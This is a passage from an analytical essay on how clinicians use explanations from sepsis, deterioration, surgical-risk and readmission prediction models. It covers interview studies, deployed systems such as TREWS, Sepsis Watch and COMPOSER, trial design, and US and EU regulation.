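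This is close to the argument that doctors prescribe lithium because trials show that it works. It also suggests that some clinicians who ask for explanations want reassurance about accuracy, which a validation study provides better than a chart. In an earlier comparison that Davidson and colleagues cite, MySurgeryRisk predicted every type of complication except cardiovascular ones better than physicians did. That result would give a surgeon a stronger reason to take the score seriously than any list of variables could.

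Clinicians also wanted to see the model succeed with their own patients. The most common suggestion for MySurgeryRisk was a personal dashboard that compared predicted complications with actual outcomes. Such a dashboard could mislead a surgeon who sees few cases. If the model correctly gives each of 50 patients a 2% risk of a certain complication, the surgeon should expect one case but would see none about 36% of the time, and might then conclude that the model exaggerates. A correct warning also looks false if the doctor acts on it and the patient recovers. Hospital-wide results would solve the first problem but not the second.

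Rahman and colleagues report that explanations matter most at the start and less once clinicians have learned to trust a system. This is plausible, and five of the German participants also said that trust grows with use. But nobody in the Australian study had used the tool in practice, so the participants were predicting how their own trust would develop. Eleven had experience only with decision support that didn't use AI, and the other three worked with paper-based systems.

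### A next step without a verdict

Surgeons wanted to know which risks they could reduce before an operation. One said that knowing only that a risk was higher "doesn't help me". Others wanted to adjust an input and see how the score would change, asking questions such as "If he quits smoking… what will happen?"

Developers can easily build such a feature, but it would show a non-smoker's score, not the risk of someone who stopped smoking three weeks ago. The German participants saw this danger in a table of counterfactuals. Six thought the counterfactuals could guide treatment, but one cardiologist warned that a colleague might wrongly give a transfusion because the table showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin. An internist noted that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP, the marker of heart strain that influenced the model most. Six participants also misread the table's three separate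 scenarios as one patient's values over time.

Many clinicians who wanted help with the next step did not want the system to choose it. A Bristol doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system". Another would trust a list of factors that supported discharge more than repeated advice that the patient could go. The surgeons objected to any tool that would decide for or against an operation, and one called the idea "icky". Suggesting options without choosing one can still narrow a doctor's thinking. One of the Bristol doctors worried that a screen with three options would make them forget a fourth. This fits the think-aloud experiment in which mentioning diuretics led more physicians to consider them.

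### From a sepsis alert to a suggested test

Zhang and colleagues went further than the other teams by building a system around the complaints they heard. All six of their participants had stopped paying attention to the Epic sepsis module, for several reasons. One emergency physician said that its alerts came so late that following them would put doctors three to four hours behind their own diagnoses. Some alerts arrived after the doctor had recorded the diagnosis and ordered antibiotics, and hospital rules still required someone to respond. Most alerts were also wrong. Zhang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 87%, which probably means that 87% of alerts were false. The emergency physician added that doctors there already face more than 20 interruptions an hour.

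Five of the six also didn't know what to do with the score. One physician doubted that a score of 10% or 90% would change their decision. Another thought a more accurate model wouldn't help, because doctors were already unsure how the current one worked.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these complaints to the module offering an answer at the last step of diagnosis, where doctors feel that it competes with them. In their account, a doctor forms hypotheses, gathers data and tests the hypotheses before deciding. Some of the interviews support this theory, but late and mostly false alerts would be enough to explain why doctors ignored the module.

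Their replacement, SepsisLab, is a prototype that supports the earlier steps. It shows the following:

- a curve of the patient's past risk and projected risk over the next four hours
- a shaded band around the curve that shows how uncertain the prediction is
- up to five laboratory tests, ranked by how much each would reduce that uncertainty
- a second curve and band that show the expected effect of the tests a clinician selects

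To calculate the uncertainty, the system fills in the missing results many times with plausible values and measures how much the score varies. It then repeats this for each missing test, treating that test's result as known, and ranks the tests by how much the variation shrinks. In the running example, a patient who is breathing fast has a score of 0.15 while lactate is unknown. Suppose lactate is high in two out of seven such patients, and the score would be 0.40 if it were high and 0.05 if it were normal. The weighted average is 0.15, but measuring lactate would show which of the two scores applies. If a sodium result could move the score by only 0.01, the system would rank lactate well above sodium.

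Zhang and colleagues hid the laboratory results in intensive-care records and tested a system that could request some of them. The model's AUC was 0.79 with none of the results, 0.89 when the system could request 9.6% of them, and 0.90 with all of them.

The same six clinicians then tried SepsisLab for about half an hour each, with data from ten past patients, five of whom had developed sepsis. All six liked the projected risk and said they would use the test suggestions. The nurse said the graph showed "the whole picture". One physician said that seeing the score go from 5 to 15 and then to 25 or 30 meant more than a single score. Another was happy to order whatever tests the model needed. The clinicians also worried about whether such a complex model would be reliable, and one warned against showing too much at once.

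This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers designed SepsisLab to address these six people's complaints and then asked the same people whether it did. Nobody used it to make a treatment decision or compared it with an ordinary risk score in an experiment, and it wasn't connected to the hospital's record system. The physician's readiness to order any test the model suggested may also be a form of over-reliance, since unnecessary tests take time and money.

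SepsisLab ranks highest the test that would most reduce the model's uncertainty, which isn't always the test that would most help the patient. For the patient who has just had a seizure, it would probably suggest lactate. The result would be high because of the seizure, so the score would rise and the uncertainty band would narrow around a wrong answer. The length of a bar in SepsisLab shows how much a test would reduce uncertainty, while in a SHAP chart it shows how much a variable raised the score, so a clinician who knows one kind of chart could easily misread the other.

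### Nurses and physicians

With the Epic module, nurses receive the alert and must acknowledge it, for example by recording that treatment has started or that they have told the physician. The physician then decides what to do. A nurse therefore needs to know whether the alert justifies a call, while a physician needs to know what to test or treat. Zhang and colleagues note that most systems show nurses and physicians the same screen, and recommend separate ones.

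The interviews provide less evidence about nurses than about physicians. Nurses made up half of the Australian group and four of the seven in Bristol, but only two of the 15 Germans and one of the six users of the Epic module, and the Toronto and surgical studies included none. Rahman and colleagues didn't break down their counts by profession. They note that Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) also stressed that explanations should fit their context, in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, a study of displays for a model that predicts deaths in paediatric intensive care. This supports designing for each role but doesn't show what nurses would want on their screen.

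### Less on the screen, more on request

Clinicians asked for many kinds of information but also for short displays, and they usually suggested putting a summary on top and the details underneath. A Bristol doctor wanted a layered system that would "not overload the user all at once". Eight of the 15 German participants wanted to combine several kinds of explanation, and one suggested showing SHAP by default and counterfactuals after a click. However, users may never open the second layer. The Epic module put its percentages in one, and five of its six users had never found them.

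A chat assistant might solve this by letting clinicians ask for what they need. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard. Both offered the same simple heart-disease model, SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if analysis. Ten people took part, but the researchers excluded five whose answers failed their quality checks. The other five were a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student, and students of physiotherapy and public health, so the study provides little evidence about practising physicians and nurses.

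The assistant and the dashboard differed most clearly when participants had to name the variable that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the variable that mattered most across all patients, because the dashboard shows both rankings side by side. Experienced clinicians probably make this serious mistake with dashboards too. When asked to describe the prediction model, one participant using the assistant described the language model behind the chat instead.

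The three participants who also gave interviews wanted one tool that combined the chat with the dashboard. They liked how easy it was to start using the assistant and how much the dashboard showed at once.

The assistant's language model isn't given the patient's results. It only chooses which calculation to run, and the software displays the output in a fixed format, so the language model can't make up a SHAP value, but it can choose the wrong calculation. Barbu and colleagues tested the language model they used on 343 sample requests, and it chose the right calculation with the right details for 87% of them. When a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, it almost always went ahead without clarifying what the user meant, and it handled only two of 15 such requests correctly. On a ward, such a mistake could produce an accurate explanation for the wrong patient.

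## Explained alerts in working hospitals

Some hospitals have run sepsis and deterioration models on real patients for years. Their staff can describe what they do with explanations, while most people interviewed about prototypes could only imagine it. These systems usually show a short list of factors beside an alert, which is much simpler than a SHAP chart, and one widely studied system shows no reasons.

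### TREWS and its starred list

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) to detect sepsis. When the model raises an alert, the physician can use a page in the patient's record to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. The page also lists the measurements the model used, with their values, and puts a star beside the most important ones, but it doesn't rank them or show numbers for their importance.

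The developers calculated the stars without SHAP, by replacing each of the patient's values in turn with the population average and measuring how far the predicted risk moved. Occlusion-1 works similarly but uses values from a healthy patient. The results don't add up to the change in risk, but that does no harm on this screen because users don't add the stars together.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. They had little time to explore the stars. None of them fully understood the model, and some thought it checked each value against a fixed threshold, as the hospital's previous alert had. A few were curious to learn more, but didn't expect knowing the logic behind an individual alert to change their decision. They trusted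 TREWS because they had watched it work on different kinds of patients, because a colleague or department head recommended it, or because they had seen how the developers tested it.

After feedback from clinicians, the developers held each alert back until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably did more than the stars to make the alerts easy to check, because a physician who went to the bedside would usually find something wrong, but it also delayed the warnings. When interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before any symptoms appeared, they suggested evidence from trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

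The 20 participants were all regular users at one hospital, so the interviews would have missed anyone who had given up on the system. The research team's affiliations include Bayesian Health, the company that now sells TREWS. Clinicians may also be wrong about what influences them, as the sepsis-dose experiment suggested. But Henry and colleagues expected a lack of interpretability to put clinicians off, and they report the opposite.

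Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Physicians or other providers entered an evaluation for 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated, so they didn't simply approve the alerts. These figures don't show whether providers rejected the right alerts, because no one outside the care team judged which patients had sepsis when the alert fired.

Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that 13 of its hospitals were using the commercial version, Bayesian Health's software, and that more would follow. The FDA's (2026) clearance documents, issued in April, describe a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High" and a summary of clinical factors that may have contributed to it. The model uses 115 items from the record, including medications, procedures and requests for specialist consultations. Some of these items reflect decisions staff have already made, so a physician who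 requests an infectious-disease consultation could later see that request among the reasons for suspecting sepsis.

### Sepsis Watch, which gives no reasons

The developers of Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model at Duke University Hospital, chose not to explain its scores. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons. Doctors already act on laboratory results without knowing how the tests work, because regulation makes the tests reliable. Specialists often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so nobody could say what a correct explanation would be. And US rules promote the same treatment whatever the cause of the sepsis, so an explanation would have less effect on treatment.

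Instead of explanations, the team gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" sheet modelled on a drug label. It lists where the developers tested the model, how accurate it was, and where not to use it, with a warning that high scores come without a rationale. The team also ran the model silently for three months before launch and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings.

Sepsis Watch sends its alerts to a rapid-response nurse, not to the treating physician. An earlier sepsis alert at Duke had appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The nurse watches a tablet that shows every emergency patient as a coloured card. For a patient in the highest risk group, the nurse reads the chart and telephones the attending physician, who decides whether to treat. At the chosen threshold, only one in five high-risk patients had or would develop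 sepsis, so most of these calls are false alarms.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight nurses who called physicians about patients flagged for sepsis, and seven emergency physicians, a few months after the system launched. Physicians asked the nurses why the system had flagged someone who didn't look septic, and one nurse admitted, "I don't know exactly why the app is populating them that way". The nurses therefore prepared what to say before calling. One would start by mentioning that the patient had come in with a cough and already had a lactate test and antibiotics, partly to show the physician that this wasn't a cold call.

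The nurse's summary is close to a clinical explanation, and it comes from a colleague who can answer questions. But it explains why the patient might have sepsis, and the nurse cannot know whether the model responded to the same facts. If the model had flagged the patient because of a mistyped value, the summary would make the flag seem better justified than it was. An attribution could help by showing the nurse which value to check before calling.

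Some physicians formed their own theories of how the model worked. One noticed that ordering blood cultures seemed to bring a call from Sepsis Watch within the hour, and found the call useless because the order "means I was thinking about infection". This theory came from repeated experience and might have been wrong, since the physician never saw what the model used. An explanation chart that listed the culture order would have revealed the pattern sooner.

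The nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did, but the difference is hard to attribute to explanation because the two groups had such different experiences of the system. Three of the eight nurses had helped to design the program, and the implementation team sent nurses data on its success. The physicians mostly encountered it through phone calls that interrupted other work, and some remembered patients it had missed. The physicians asked for feedback on cases that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught, similar to the personal dashboard that the surgeons wanted for MySurgeryRisk.

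Some nurses waited for more results to reach the record before they felt confident enough to call, which shortened the early warning. After the interviews, the team stopped requiring calls about patients whom a physician had already treated or cleared. They also made the display's risk trend lines less prominent, although trends are among the features clinicians most often request in interviews. More recent work has concentrated on the model's accuracy at other sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*.

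### COMPOSER and the fall in deaths

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that predicts sepsis in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. When a nurse opens the chart of a high-risk patient, an alert lists the top reasons for the prediction and offers three answers: the nurse suspects no infection, tests or treatment are already under way, or the nurse will notify the doctor immediately. The model marks patients unlike those in its training data as "indeterminate" instead of scoring them, which partly meets the Toronto physicians' request to know when a model may be unreliable.

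The departments had about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses closed only 6% of them without choosing a response, and chose to notify the doctor for about 55%. Boussina and colleagues recorded these responses, but not whether nurses first read the reasons given for an alert.

In the five months after launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without the system, a difference of 22 patients among 1,152. The rate before launch was 10.3%, so less than half of the estimated reduction was observed. The rest depends on a statistical forecast that the rate would otherwise have risen, which is reasonable because most of the five months were in winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. The decrease was significant at only one of the two departments.

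Patients also received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify the doctor. For an 80-year-old man with fairly typical illness, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse answered that they suspected no infection. The notification may not explain all of this difference, because nurses who suspect infection have usually noticed something that a doctor would probably have noticed too. Boussina and colleagues didn't measure outcomes for patients who turned out not to have sepsis, and some of them may have received antibiotics they didn't need. In earlier testing at the same sensitivity, about four in five of COMPOSER's warnings were for patients without sepsis.

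### Scores for deterioration

Epic's Deterioration Index is probably the most common model of this kind. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, hundreds of hospitals have adopted it since 2017. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using 31 measures from the record. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied its use at Stanford Hospital, where a score of 65 alerts the patient's nurse and physician together, with instructions to hold a short structured discussion and go through a checklist. At that threshold, about one alert in five was correct, and the model caught about one in five of the patients who deteriorated.

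When staff follow a checklist, their next steps are the same whichever variables raised the score, so the reasons for the score may matter less. Brown and colleagues suggested this about nurses who follow protocols. Nurses and physicians also see alerts in different places and on different devices. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a study on six general medicine units, describes physicians who move between units all day and read the record on mobile devices, while nurses stay on one unit with a computer. A bar chart that a nurse can read easily may be useless on a physician's phone.

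An explanation can't rescue a score that arrives too late. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient stays. Three of them had these median warning times at their high-risk thresholds:

| Score | How it works | Median warning |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine-learned collection of decision trees | 11 hours |
| NEWS | Points that a nurse can add up by hand | 8 hours |
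| Epic Deterioration Index | Regression on 31 measures | 1 hour |

Doctors who get the reasons for an alert an hour before a patient collapses will often have seen them already. NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, was also more accurate than Epic's index, and it needs no attribution because its points already show what each measurement contributes. Epic's index is a regression, which adds up weighted variables on the log-odds scale, so it could be almost as easy to read, but Epic keeps the model proprietary. eCART was the most accurate of the six and the only one whose predictions a person couldn't follow without added explanation. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) tested its latest version, a model of the same type, on new patients in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*.

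CONCERN looks for patterns in nurses' record-keeping that suggest a nurse is worried, such as closer monitoring or extra comments, rather than relying on measurements alone. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that colleagues rarely read these comments, even though a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before the vital signs change. Variables that record staff actions make attributions misleading in a sepsis model, but CONCERN is designed to use them. A nurse who has been checking the patient every hour already knows about the "frequent checks", but a physician on another floor may learn from them that a colleague is uneasy and call.

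### Separating the reasons from the rest of the system

Staff answered 89% of TREWS alerts and about 94% of COMPOSER alerts, and both systems show reasons. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. Visible reasons may not be why staff responded more often to TREWS and COMPOSER, because the systems differ in many other ways. COMPOSER gave each nurse fewer than two alerts a month, and the commentary attributes much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. Epic's module also calculates each factor's contribution, although most of the users Zhang and colleagues interviewed had never found it.

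The same commentary describes how Epic's model depended on what clinicians already suspected. Its success at picking out high-risk patients was 87% overall, but fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Auditors reviewing many explanations could spot this kind of fault more easily than a nurse reading a single alert.

Outcome studies evaluate whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanations. In the main study of TREWS outcomes, patients were about 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alert, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Every alert came with the same starred list, so the stars can't account for the difference between the patients whose alerts clinicians acted on and the rest. The COMPOSER study compared the periods before and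 after launch, and the launch included the alert, the reasons, a chat button for reaching the doctor, and months of training.

A randomised trial that compares an explained alert with ordinary care can show whether the alert helps patients, but not whether the explanation does. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes a trial of this kind, which randomises clusters at two sites and measures deaths, cardiac arrests, length of stay and readmissions. The control clusters get neither the warning nor the reasons for it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of systems for emergency departments, found that only three of 11 studies had measured clinical outcomes. One of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, also compared an alert with ordinary care, and 68% of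 sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and about 60% without it.

None of these studies showed the reasons for some alerts and hid them for others. A hospital that already has the software could do this fairly easily by sending every alert as usual and hiding the reasons in a random half. Deaths would be an impractical outcome to measure, because if the reasons were responsible for a tenth of COMPOSER's estimated effect, detecting their share would take about 750,000 patients with sepsis, or some 250 years of admissions at those two departments. Staff responses would be more practical, since detecting a change from 55% to 60% in the share of alerts that a nurse passes on would take about 3,000 alerts, or roughly 13 months' worth.

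A higher share would be an improvement only if it came from the right patients. If one alert in five is correct, a hospital would need more than five years to collect 3,000 correct alerts, so a trial that separates correct from false alerts would need many hospitals. TREWS had enough alerts for this, with nearly 32,000 from five hospitals in two years.

### Readmission scores

Reports on how staff use the factors behind readmission predictions are much harder to find than reports on building the models. *Personalized predictions of patient outcomes during and after hospitalization using artificial intelligence* trained models on about 1.5 million hospital stays and used several methods to show which variables mattered. Its 30-day readmission model had an AUC of 0.76. The study used only past records, so it doesn't show how discharge nurses would use the factors.

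The question matters more for readmission than for sepsis, because so many of the strong predictors are fixed. Suppose the average risk is 14%, and a patient about to go home has a risk of 30%:

| Variable | SHAP value (percentage points) | Can staff change it before discharge? |
|---|---|---|
| Three admissions in the past year | +8 | No |
| Age 84 | +4 | No |
| Lives alone | +3 | Rarely |
| No follow-up appointment | +1 | Yes |

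A display of the top three variables would leave out the only one that the discharge nurse can act on directly. Booking the appointment would lower the score by about a point, but the patient's real risk might fall by more or not at all. The fixed factors still help a hospital rank patients. If it can telephone ten patients a week after discharge, it can choose the ten with the highest scores without knowing the reasons for them.

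Discharge from intensive care is a partial exception, because even risk factors a doctor can't change can bear on whether to keep a patient another day. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* describes a model that predicts which patients may have to return within three days. Known risk factors include age, other illnesses and where the patient was admitted from, all of which are fixed. The model is an explainable boosting machine, which clinicians can read directly because it mostly adds up one curve for each variable. This removes most of the trouble with interactions, but the study is about building and testing the model and doesn't show how doctors would use the curves on a busy unit.

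### Why vendors show the factors

Vendors show factors partly because clinicians ask for them and a list is easy to add, but US law gives them another reason. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it. The FDA's guidance on such software focuses on the same condition. A list of factors looks like a basis that clinicians can review, but by Fok and Weld's standard it shows how the score came about without helping anyone check whether it is right. A list also doesn't guarantee the exemption. The commercial version of TREWS has one, but Bayesian Health still got it cleared as a device, in the FDA's category for software that predicts or diagnoses sepsis.

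The European Union's AI Act gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the clinician. Under Article 86, that person can ask whoever used the AI system for a clear account of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including triage of emergency patients but not medical software in general. A patient whom a triage system had given low priority would learn little from a chart of SHAP values. The hospital would have to explain how much weight the nurse gave to the score and what else the nurse considered.
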